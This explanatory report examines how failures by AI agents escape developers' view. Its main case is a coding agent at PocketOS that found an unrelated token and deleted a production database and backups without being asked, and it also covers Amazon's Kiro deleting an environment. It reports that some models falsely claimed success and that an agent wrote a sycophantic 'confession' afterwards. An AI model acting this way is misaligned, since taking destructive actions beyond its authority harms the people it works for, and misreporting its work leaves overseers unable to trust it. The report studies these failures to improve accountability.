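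Some details in the press are wrong or doubtful. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April 2026 that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, Friday 24 April, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) wrongly gives "Friday, April 25". Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. He had already restored the old backup by then, and he doesn't give the length of the outage.

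### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, that it had not read Railway's documentation, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane published this reply as a written confession, and several headlines repeated it.

The agent's reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, and no log could confirm that the model "guessed" anything. The model generated the reply afterwards, from the conversation and a question that already implied a mistake. Live Science notes that AI systems produce text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

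Other parts of the agent's reply could be checked against a full transcript, which would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The agent also quoted one of its standing rules, which is narrower than Crane's reading of it. The rule forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asks for them, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent argued that the deletion was far worse than the commands the rule names, which is a sensible view of the rule's purpose. The published text also contains a general rule against guessing, but no rule about databases.

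The agent's confession may be more useful for finding such cases than for explaining them. If Anthropic kept the text, a search for agents that admit to destroying data could find this session. The same search would miss the case of the pharmacy's 500 boxes, because that agent's transcript showed no mistake.

### What each company controlled and what it said

| Company | What it controlled | Its public account |
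|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Where it stored the token, its own written rules for the agent, whether it kept a separate copy of its data | Blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups |
| Anysphere | Cursor's standing instructions and its limits on commands | None that Tom's Hardware had seen when the data came back |
| Anthropic | The model | None that Tom's Hardware had seen; Live Science was awaiting a reply |
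| Railway | What its tokens allowed, the delete function, its backups | A valid token had authorised the request, but several of its own designs needed changing |

Crane considered Railway's faults arguably worse than Cursor's, because they affected every Railway customer with live data. He also accused Cursor of advertising protections that it didn't deliver, citing a December 2025 case in which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent. He said he would write separately about the model's responsibility, but he defended his choice of model because he expected vendors to tell him that he should have used a better one.

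Many readers blamed Crane himself. The headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, quotes the verdict that it was entirely his fault. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports the criticism that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, to which Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, sides more with the critics and stresses that the agent "was allowed" to change live systems. Both descriptions fit the facts, because nobody gave the agent the token, but PocketOS kept it in a file the agent could read and did not know what the token could do.

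Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, gave the company's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explains that Railway's API carried out the request as it would have for any script with a valid token. Crane had complained that customers could not limit what a token allows. Abdelwahab disputes this, since Railway offered tokens restricted to a single project, but he concedes that its process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

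He also concedes that the API deleted volumes immediately, while Railway's website delayed deletion by 48 hours. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. He explains that the backups only seemed lost because the old API route made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps separate disaster-recovery copies at another site.

As far as the press could tell, Railway was the only vendor in the case to publish an explanation that week. It also changed its product to delay deletions. The delay will protect Railway's customers whichever model they use, but it won't help a customer of another hosting company whose agent finds a similar token.

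### How the incident databases record it

Two public collections of AI incidents record the case, and both attribute it mainly to the AI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* names Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers of the system and PocketOS and Crane as its deployers. It lists Railway's API among the systems involved but does not give Railway a role. An automatic classifier labeled the main cause as "AI" and the type of risk as a lack of capability or robustness.

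The three press reports attached to the entry all retell Crane's post, so together they provide only one person's account. One of them, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), notes that Crane blamed Railway's architecture more than the agent. That view doesn't appear in the classification.

The OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" and doesn't mention Railway. A model generated the entry, and the OECD cautions that the text doesn't represent its official views. The entry also misclassifies the case as real estate, presumably because PocketOS serves "rental" businesses, which rent out cars.

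A researcher counting model failures in these two collections would include PocketOS, while one using Railway's explanation might instead count a badly chosen token and a missing delay. Neither would be wrong, but their totals would differ, and readers would need to know which rule each had used to compare them.

### Amazon's "user error"

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service the previous December. According to the report, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It added that the interruption affected one service in one region and that the same problem could arise with any developer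 tool or manual action.

These accounts hardly conflict. The newspaper described who chose the deletion, and Amazon described why it was possible. Amazon's remark about manual action is the part that bears on blame, because it implies that someone else with the same access might have done the same damage. That is true of almost any powerful permission, but Amazon's reply offered no evidence on whether an engineer would have been as likely to delete the environment.

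Amazon was unusually well placed to find the cause because it made the agent, employed the engineers and ran the service. It did not face the gaps between companies that hide most failures. Its remedies included a change to the setup, mandatory peer review before changes to live systems, which would limit mistakes by engineers as well as by agents.

### Why blame moves to the customer

Contracts assign much of the responsibility in advance. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms made customers responsible for judging whether outputs suited their purpose and whether a person should review them. OpenAI's business terms had a similar clause. Both companies generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid over the previous year. Anthropic's usage policy also required a qualified professional to check the output in sensitive fields such as law and healthcare. If an integrator skips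 that check and someone is harmed, the developer can point to the breach without examining the model.

Permissions have a similar effect. After an accident, an operator can usually look up what access a token gave, but nobody can look up why the model used it. Someone is clearly responsible for an excessive permission, whereas the model's behaviour is probabilistic, and one accident gives a very poor estimate of how often a model would behave that way.

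Logs also tend to attribute an agent's actions to the customer. The command Crane published includes the token but nothing that identifies an AI agent, so Railway's log would presumably show a customer deleting its own storage. Showing that the model had acted against the customer's wishes would require the agent's transcript, which sat with Cursor and perhaps Anthropic. An operator without its own copy has only the damage and the permissions it chose as evidence.

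### When the model changes under the same name

An integrator may also be unable to tell whether the model has changed. Suppose an agent that worked in March starts making mistakes in April, and the integrator changed its own code in between. The integrator's engineers will naturally suspect their own change, even if the developer also replaced the model, a safety filter or the instructions it adds to every request.

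*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how far outsiders can detect changes that materially affect a model's behaviour but are not publicly disclosed. It scores nine developers that sell access to their own models on 29 questions, such as whether the developer publishes a record of changes and whether its safety reports name the exact version that customers can use. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, although Cohere earned a slightly higher share of its applicable points than OpenAI did.

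| What outsiders can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in the API | 9 of 9 |
| A public record of releases | 8 of 9 |
| Documented identifiers that customers can fix to one version | 5 of 9 |
| A list showing which version each general model name currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked as such in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Proof that the model served is the one in the safety report | 0 of 9 |

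Developers document launches and prices much better than changes in behaviour. Only three or four of the nine developers describe behaviour changes version by version (the paper's text and score give different numbers). DeepSeek kept the same general name for its chat model for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. An integrator using that name would have had to follow DeepSeek's release notes to know that the model in its product had changed.

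Fixing the model version helps. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic's model identifiers have stayed tied to one version since the Claude 4.6 generation, which includes the model that PocketOS used. But a fixed model can still behave differently if a company changes the filters or instructions around it, or if it runs on a different hosting service. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Of seven hosting services, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model, a setting that can affect the output.

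The study measures disclosure, so it can't show how often developers make silent changes. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence for it. The researchers used only public documents and ordinary API access, so a large customer might learn more under a private agreement. The study does show that better practice is feasible. Replicate, another hosting service, gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents, so a customer who records it can check later whether anything has changed.

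A switch of model can make blame harder to assign even when it is visible. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* lists an automatic downgrade to Claude Opus 4.8 and a collision between variables as possible contributors. The AI developer would be responsible for the downgrade, but the collision would probably be a fault in the setup.

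### What "misconfigured" means

There is a strong case for holding operators responsible, because they choose the permissions. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected PocketOS from any model, as well as from a thief or an employee's mistake. Even Crane, who blamed the vendors, argued that written instructions to a model are only advisory and that the real limits belong in token systems and APIs. No developer can promise that a model will never take a harmful step. An operator that gives an agent access to its only copy of important data takes a risk it could often easily avoid.

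But calling the setup "misconfigured" can also obscure a change in the risks it faces. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's API had always worked this way, and that automated scripts relied on it. A script does only what its author wrote. An engineer with a login problem in a test environment would probably have asked a colleague for the right credentials rather than use an old token from an unrelated file. The same permissions became dangerous once they were available to an agent that would search for a token and use it. In that sense, the operator's mistake was trusting the model to behave like a careful employee, and the model's failure to do so is part of the cause.

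Operators also have little information for deciding how cautious to be. PocketOS could not have known whether its model would do something like this once in a hundred tasks or once in a million. The developer is better placed to estimate that rate because it can test the model at scale and, on some channels, study many customers' traffic.

### Changing one thing at a time

Testing separates these causes better than arguing about fault. One test runs the task with a different model but the same setup, including the instructions, tools, files and permissions. A second test keeps the model and changes the setup. If the failure rate changes in the first test, the model is a cause, and if it changes in the second, the setup is a cause.

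For PocketOS, a tester could build a copy of the staging environment, put a token with broad permissions in an unrelated file, and connect the agent to a fake version of Railway that records deletions without carrying them out. Suppose the tester ran each combination 1,000 times and got these invented results.

| | Broad token | Token limited to the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 live databases deleted | 0 |
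| Model B | 4 live databases deleted | 0 |

Replacing model A with model B while keeping the broad token would prevent 16 of 20 deletions (80%), and narrowing the token while keeping model A would prevent all 20 (100%). These figures add up to 180% because most of the deletions needed both causes, so removing either one would have prevented them. The blame therefore can't be divided into an operator's share and a model's share that add up to 100%. The same happens in epidemiology, where the shares of lung cancer cases attributed to smoking and to asbestos can add up to more than 100%.

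Some studies come close to these comparisons. Advani's customer-service tests kept the simulated tasks the same and varied the models, and some models falsely claimed success far more often than others. Penda Health kept its default model but changed the software and coached its clinicians, and fewer visits then ended with an unresolved warning.

The test can also show that the model is not at fault. If a tool described as sending one reminder actually sends ten thousand, every model that calls it will cause the same flood. Correcting the tool would solve the problem.

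A more capable model isn't always safer in these comparisons. A weaker agent might have stopped at the login problem, but the agent at PocketOS was capable enough to search the files, recognise a token and write a working command. The useful comparison is between models that can all do this but differ in how often they stop to ask.

If a model deletes the database once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. The tester also needs the exact model version, which the developer may have retired or replaced by then. Each company has only part of what the test needs. The operator or integrator has the setup, while the developer has the old models and cheap computing power.

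Contracts may also make failures harder to assign. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses on competing products that could be read that way. An operator comparing models for its own use would probably not count as a competitor, but an independent investigator would be less sure of this.

### Failures that leave the model's record

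If all 20 deletions by model A had happened at real companies, and each company had filed its case as a configuration error, the developer's records would show no deletions for model A. They would show none for model B either, so the developer couldn't see from them that the new model was five times safer in this respect. The probability of the developer attributing a failure to its model would be zero, so more usage would add no evidence.

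The developer would also have less reason to train the model to stop and ask, because its incident reports would include no cases where asking would have helped. Each customer would fix its own permissions after its own accident, and the next customer would not benefit from the fix.

Filing the failure only under "AI" also leaves out useful details. The OECD entry, for example, contains nothing about tokens or delayed deletion that a hosting company could learn from. Air accident investigators avoid this problem by listing contributing factors alongside the probable cause. An incident report for an agent could likewise record the model version, the permission and the missing safeguard, so that each company could count the factors it can change.

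### Court rulings

Courts have mostly approached the question of who is responsible for a failure from the injured person's side. They can hold an operator liable for what its software did without deciding why.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) arose because the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot probably didn't use a large language model. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and no software supplier was a party to the case.

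A German regional court in Kiel reached a similar result in 2024. A business information website had wrongly reported that a company faced removal from the commercial register, because the website's software had matched an official notice to the wrong company. The court held the website liable even though the process was fully automatic. Neither case involved an agent that deletes data or places orders, but the reasoning would extend fairly easily to such an agent, since both operators had chosen to let software act for them.

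American courts have let some claims proceed against companies further up the supply chain. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim against a company that sells software for screening job applicants. The judge reasoned that Workday could count as an agent of the employers who had delegated part of their hiring to it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a judge in Florida let a mother pursue claims over the death of her son, who had used the company's chatbots. She also sued Google, alleging that it made a component. Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties in the Florida case agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claim about components never went to trial.

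### The EU's new product liability rules

EU Directive 2024/2853 on defective products counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It will cover products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The maker of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of any component whose defect made the product defective. A component can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that the product needs to work. A language model that an integrator reaches through an API seems to qualify, although courts have not yet decided this. If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Neither can exclude its liability to that person by contract, so a developer's terms with its integrator would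 affect only how the two companies divide the cost.

The component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the finished product's design or from the product maker's instructions. A developer would probably use this defence where an integrator had granted excessive permissions, and the comparison between models would help a court to judge it. The comparison wouldn't settle the matter, because under the directive a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The claimant would have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

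Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But a developer with a zero data retention agreement would normally have no transcript to disclose, and the disclosure rule doesn't require companies to create one when the system runs.

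Under these rules, only individuals can claim, for death or injury, damage to private property, or the loss of data not used professionally. PocketOS could not have recovered its business losses this way even if it had been a European company, and the pharmacy couldn't claim for its spoiled antibiotics. Both would have to rely on their contracts and national law. A patient who became seriously ill because the wholesaler had run out might have a claim in principle, but would first have to discover that an AI agent had placed the order.

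## How the growth of agents changes the gap

An agent can act many times before anyone looks at its work. When it does, the developer's records contain fewer reactions from people than a chatbot's records would, and more output from software, such as error messages and test results. Whether the visibility gap widens depends largely on which of the two is better evidence of the outcome, and that varies with the product and the kind of work.

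### More actions for each instruction

In a chat, the user usually reads each answer, and a complaint in the next message may be the only sign that the answer was wrong. Agents take many more actions between messages. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100.

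A model read the transcripts and estimated who made each decision. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. The deletion at PocketOS was an execution decision, and the founder learned of it only afterwards.

Some sessions contain no reaction from the user. In its June index of how people use Claude, Anthropic compared sessions that produced blog posts. The median session took 13 rounds in its chat product or in Cowork, its agent for office work, but had a single prompt in Claude Code. A session with one prompt doesn't show whether the person published the post or threw it away.

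Long chains also leave more room for mistakes. If each step independently had a hypothetical 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 4% over four steps and 33% over 40. Agents fix some of their own mistakes, so the finished work would be wrong less often than that.

The chains could get much longer. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about as far as METR's current tasks can measure reliably. These tests involve no human interaction or real consequences. In everyday use, Anthropic found that half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% ran for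 more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from 25 minutes the previous autumn, but they shortened somewhat afterwards. People seem to delegate less than the models can handle, so the gap could widen as people get used to delegating, even if models don't improve.

### Effects on systems that other people own

Agents increasingly use tools that take actions, rather than only read or analyse data. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tracked 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that take actions rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not observe whether agents called the tools.

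Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. If an agent calls a tool that only places orders, the developer at least knows what kind of effect to expect, but a mouse click could do anything the website allows.

The owner of a website that an agent visits often has no relationship with the agent's developer and may not realise that the visitor was an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only seven published stable identifiers that a website could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that a website could verify where they came from. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documented practice of telling users or third parties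 by default that they were dealing with an AI.

An owner who finds a wrong booking will therefore often blame a person. This lowers *d*, the chance that the developer records a failure as the model's.

### Forty calls to three developers

In another invented example, a pharmacy's software company builds a purchasing agent that runs every night and makes 40 model calls per run. It uses a cheap model from developer A to summarise emails from suppliers, a stronger model from developer B to plan purchases, and a model from developer C to place orders and write to patients.

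One night, a supplier emails that an inhaler will be out of stock for three months. The supplier can send a stronger version, but patients will need a new prescription for it. The software company has instructed A's model to give only the product, its availability and any alternative, so the model writes "out of stock, alternative available". B's model plans to order 60 of the alternative and tell the patients who use the old inhaler that theirs will be ready on Friday. C's model carries out the plan.

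On Friday afternoon the patients arrive with their old prescriptions, and the pharmacist can't give them the stronger inhaler. Their doctors' offices are closed until Monday, and some patients run out over the weekend.

| Developer | Calls | What it receives | How its part looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | One supplier email per call | Short, accurate summaries that follow the instructions |
| B | 10 | The summaries and the stock levels | A sensible plan |
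| C | 6 | The plan and the replies from the ordering and messaging tools | An accepted order and 60 delivered messages |

To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the supplier's email, which developer A has, with the messages to patients, which developer C has. Developer B has neither. Even if all three kept everything and read it carefully, none would have a strong reason to think that anything had gone wrong, and none has a record of the patients who went without an inhaler.

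The software company could find the cause because its program made all 40 calls, and a safer instruction would fix this workflow. But unless the company reported the problem, the model's developers would not learn that short summaries had caused harm, and other companies might be giving the same instruction.

Getting all three models from one developer would help only if that developer could tell that the calls belonged together, and Anthropic can't reliably do that for its public API. Anthropic explained in its March index that even its own product, Claude Code, splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the index's analysis then labels as distinct tasks.

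It isn't clear how many real workflows use models from more than one developer. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed people who build agents and found that 59% of deployed agents used more than one model, though only 22 people answered that question. Some teams sent simple subtasks to cheaper models, and some kept an old model running because its replacement broke their agent. Both can happen with a single developer's models, so the share of agents that use models from more than one developer is probably lower than 59%.

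### Fewer people reading each step

Experienced users check an agent's individual steps less often. In Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The developer therefore sees fewer approvals but more interruptions, which often come with a correction that is more informative than a click on "approve".

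People also have limited time to watch what agents do. An Anthropic study of its own staff found that by August 2026 the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, so people were still involved, but their attention limited how much the agents could do. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports an estimate from the same study that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced. Staff at an AI company probably use agents far more than most people do, so other workplaces may not have reached this point.

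Staufer and colleagues found six products in which a deployed agent can start when an email arrives or a database changes, and finish without human involvement. The only human-written text in the developer's record of such a run might be the standing instructions, which someone may have written months earlier.

### What tool results add

A developer can see much more of an action when an agent carries it out than when a person does so on a chatbot's advice. If the pharmacist in the earlier example had asked a chatbot how much antibiotic to order and then typed the order into the wholesaler's website, the developer would have had the question and the answer but would not have known whether anyone placed an order. With the agent, the developer received the order and perhaps the wholesaler's reply, though not the outcome. Arguments that agents widen the gap often compare them with an ideal in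 which the developer sees everything, but a chatbot doing the same job is a fairer comparison.

The advantage is clearest in software. Someone who copies a chatbot's code into a program and gets an error may give up without the AI developer ever learning of it. A coding agent runs the program itself, and the error message goes back to the model in the next request. The developer can then see the failure, the attempted repair and whether the tests pass. Passing tests are limited evidence, as METR's study of maintainers showed, but chat transcripts often contain no test results at all.

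An agent with a continuing job may also receive information about outcomes later. If the pharmacy's agent handled email as well as stock, the disposal contractor's bill for 450 boxes would eventually pass through the model. But the bill would arrive in a different request, weeks after the order, so the developer would still need some way to connect the two, though a person at the pharmacy could do so easily.

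Outside China, nearly all of the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Leon Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that this dependence on a few developers creates potential single points of failure, but also opportunities for monitoring. A fault that appears in hundreds of products could show up in one developer's traffic long before any one integrator had enough cases to notice a pattern. The developer loses this advantage on channels where it keeps no data.

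### Agents that developers run themselves

Developers see most when they run the agent as well as the model. Staufer and colleagues contrast OpenAI, which controls both the model and the surrounding software in ChatGPT Agent, with HubSpot, a business-software company whose customers use its platform to build their own agents with OpenAI's models. Those customers can't inspect how the model works, and they may use their agents in settings HubSpot didn't anticipate.

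These products are no longer only for programmers. Hale (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* that Anthropic had made its office agent available on phones and in the browser. When a task moves from an integrator's product to the developer's own, the developer can follow the session from start to finish.

In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic checked a model's labels against telemetry, the data the product records automatically. In more than 90% of the sessions the model had labelled as writing or changing code, the telemetry showed that code had changed. Anthropic would not normally be able to run this check on an outside integrator's traffic.

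Anthropic measured success in two ways. In the first, a model judged from the transcript whether the user had achieved their goal. The second, "verified success", also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved set of changes or explicit confirmation from the user. Among users with at least intermediate expertise in the task, 91% to 92% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 28% to 33% were verified successes. The difference includes sessions that succeeded only partly and sessions with no hard evidence either way. So even in the developer's own coding product, where evidence is easiest to get, most sessions could not be confirmed as successes from the transcript.

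The stricter measure also depends on what people type. Managers had slightly higher verified success than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests that managers may be more likely to confirm when they get what they asked for. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't observe whether people later used or discarded the code.

The study left out non-interactive use, in which a program rather than a person starts the agent, though Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. In non-interactive use nobody is there to confirm or correct the work, so Anthropic can probably learn less from Claude Code as a whole than the study's 400,000 sessions suggest.

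### Supervised agents and invisible corrections

Many agents in business use are much simpler than the 40-call example. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey answers about 86 systems in pilot or full use. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, 47% took fewer than five, and 92.5% served people rather than other software. Of the 20 teams, 16 had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance.

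Programmers are cautious too when the stakes are high. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that programmers working on large companies' live software usually delegated only small, well-defined tasks. One participant described tasks that took the agent from a few dozen seconds to a minute.

This is good evidence that the agents of 2025 were not running businesses by themselves. However, Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and caution against reading their figures as fixed rates. Teams may also have loosened the limits since then because of newer models.

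Supervision improves safety more than it narrows the visibility gap, though. A short, closely supervised workflow can be quite safe and still teach the model's developer very little. In one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed, the agent recommends a repair to a live system and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. If the engineer spots a mistake and does something else, the developer may see only the recommendation and count it as a good one.

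### Work whose results arrive late

Pan and colleagues found that few agents outside coding get a quick automatic check on their work. One team's agent, which helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, gets feedback only through consequences such as financial losses or delays for patients. A delay may become apparent weeks after the agent has finished, and the insurer and the clinic hold the records.

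Estimates of how much agents do outside software depend on what researchers count. Software tools accounted for 90% of downloads in Stein's data. Pan and colleagues counted deployed systems, each of which could belong to several fields, and found 48% in technology, 44% in finance and banking, and 42% in corporate services. Software's share is larger in counts of activity because coding agents make so many calls.

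Use is also shifting within coding products. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. In a November 2026 study of research use covering 207,049 sessions, Anthropic found that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

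When an agent analyzes data, the developer can see whether the code that draws a chart runs or fails. But mistakes such as using the wrong column, or leaving out patients who dropped out of a trial, may emerge only when someone relies on the conclusion. If people use an agent less for debugging and more for data analysis, the gap could therefore widen even though the agent, the product and the amount of stored data stay the same.

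Some consequences have no link to any particular session. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports that people interviewed at 58 companies using Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A company's decision not to advertise a job would not appear in any agent's transcript.

### Where the gap widens and where it narrows

The gap probably narrows when a developer's own agent does work that software can check, such as fixing a program that has good tests. It probably widens when an integrator's agent acts on other people's systems without supervision and the results come late, as in purchasing, insurance or care. Many cases lie in between. For example, an integrator's coding agent sends the developer plenty of test results, but in requests that the developer can't reliably link together.

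The gap can also shrink as a share of tasks while growing in total. Suppose a developer can't see the outcomes of 90% of 1,000 chat tasks and 60% of 10,000 agent tasks (all invented figures). The share of unseen outcomes is a third lower for agent tasks, but the number is 6,000 rather than 900. Someone judging a model's reliability would care mostly about the share, while someone worried about unreported harm would care more about the number and how serious each case is.

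None of these studies measured either quantity. Anthropic's sessions have no independent record of outcomes, Pan and colleagues asked builders how their agents work, and Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with companies. There is also no figure for how many workflows involve more than one developer, or for how much harm comes from sequences of steps that each look fine. To measure the change directly, researchers would have to give the same jobs to a chatbot and to an agent, follow up on the results as Penda's researchers did with patients, and check how many failures appeared in the developer's records.

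## Ways to give developers data on outcomes

In the pharmacy example, the developer had the order for 500 boxes and the pharmacy had the bill for destroying 450 of them, but nothing connected the two records. Some of the methods below would connect records that companies already keep. The others, which cost more, would have someone find out what happened and tell the developer.

### Codes that link requests

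An integrator can attach a short code to each request so that the developer can tell which requests come from the same user or session. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a code for each user of the integrator's product but does not require one. The integrator creates it by hashing the username or email address, which gives the same result each time and is hard to reverse. For visitors who have not logged in, the integrator can send a session ID instead.

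Developers collect these codes to stop misuse. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a user whose code is tied to a clear violation loses access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual code. Integrators have a reason to send the codes, because a developer that can't tell users apart may penalize them all. OpenRouter resells access to many models, and its *User tracking* warns customers that requests without a code share one identity, so one person's violation can affect the whole account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes passing such codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

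Coding agents also send session IDs. NVIDIA's *Session IDs*, a guide to its software for running models, lists the IDs that Claude Code sends for the session, each helper agent and the agent that started the helper. A server can use these IDs to work out which agent delegated each task, and to which helper. Integrators could send similar IDs through the public API with a few lines of code. Anthropic has called for companies to develop ways to link such requests while protecting privacy.

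Session codes would let a developer see that an agent had paid ten refunds to the same account. A user code would be more useful when results come late. If the pharmacy's agent also handled its email, the disposal bill would carry the same user code as the order five weeks earlier, but a developer that deletes its logs after 30 days could not match the bill to the order. A code that lasts for years also lets the developer build a detailed picture of one person. Rao and colleagues repeat a warning that even a code that reveals nothing by itself can help identify someone when combined with the times and details of an agent's activity.

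### Identifiers that outsiders can read

The wholesaler that shipped 500 boxes never saw the developer's codes and had no way to know that an agent had placed the order. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) set out an early plan in which agents carry an identifier that shows the other party an agent is involved, and possibly which one. In a request to a website, the identifier could be one extra line of text. It could also link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the people accountable for it. If someone reported a scam, a regulator could look up the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

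*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares linking an agent to a legally responsible person or company with putting licence plates on cars. The name need not be public, since an intermediary could hold it and release it when there is good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Existing tools don't do this well, because internet addresses change and several people can share one, and an access token for one service can't link an agent's activity there to what it does elsewhere.

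*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes how several services could use an agent's identifier. In its example, an agent that recommends things to buy malfunctions and floods discussion forums. One forum can block it, but the agent can move on to the next. If every service can read the identifier, they can all flag the same agent.

With an identifier, the wholesaler knows whom to contact, but someone there must still notice that the order is odd and report it. In the earlier invented calculation, the chance *d* that a failure reached the developer's records and was attributed to the model was 0.03, partly because people traced only 40% of the failures they noticed to an AI system. If they traced all of them, *d* would rise to 0.5 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075. A developer that received no reports from a million tasks could then rule out more than 40 failures, instead of more than 100.

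The main drawback of identifiers is that companies must coordinate, because an identifier is useful only if other companies recognise it. Attackers could also steal identifiers or use them to find agents worth targeting. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should support standards that include identifiers. Few of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied published stable identifiers.

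### Credentials that name the user and the agent

A website may also need to know who sent an agent and what that person allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting this information in a cryptographically signed credential that the website can check. The proposal would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with" buttons.

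South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's agent that can read text but not video. It logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as a doctor who can see everything. The agent makes a diagnosis without a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat about missing information. If the credential had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

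Current login systems make it difficult to distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0 assumes a person is present to give consent and that one program is connecting to one service. An agent that works overnight and hands tasks to other agents fits neither assumption, so companies often let it reuse the person's token. The service's log then shows only the person. An "on-behalf-of" token solves this by recording the user and the agent in separate fields.

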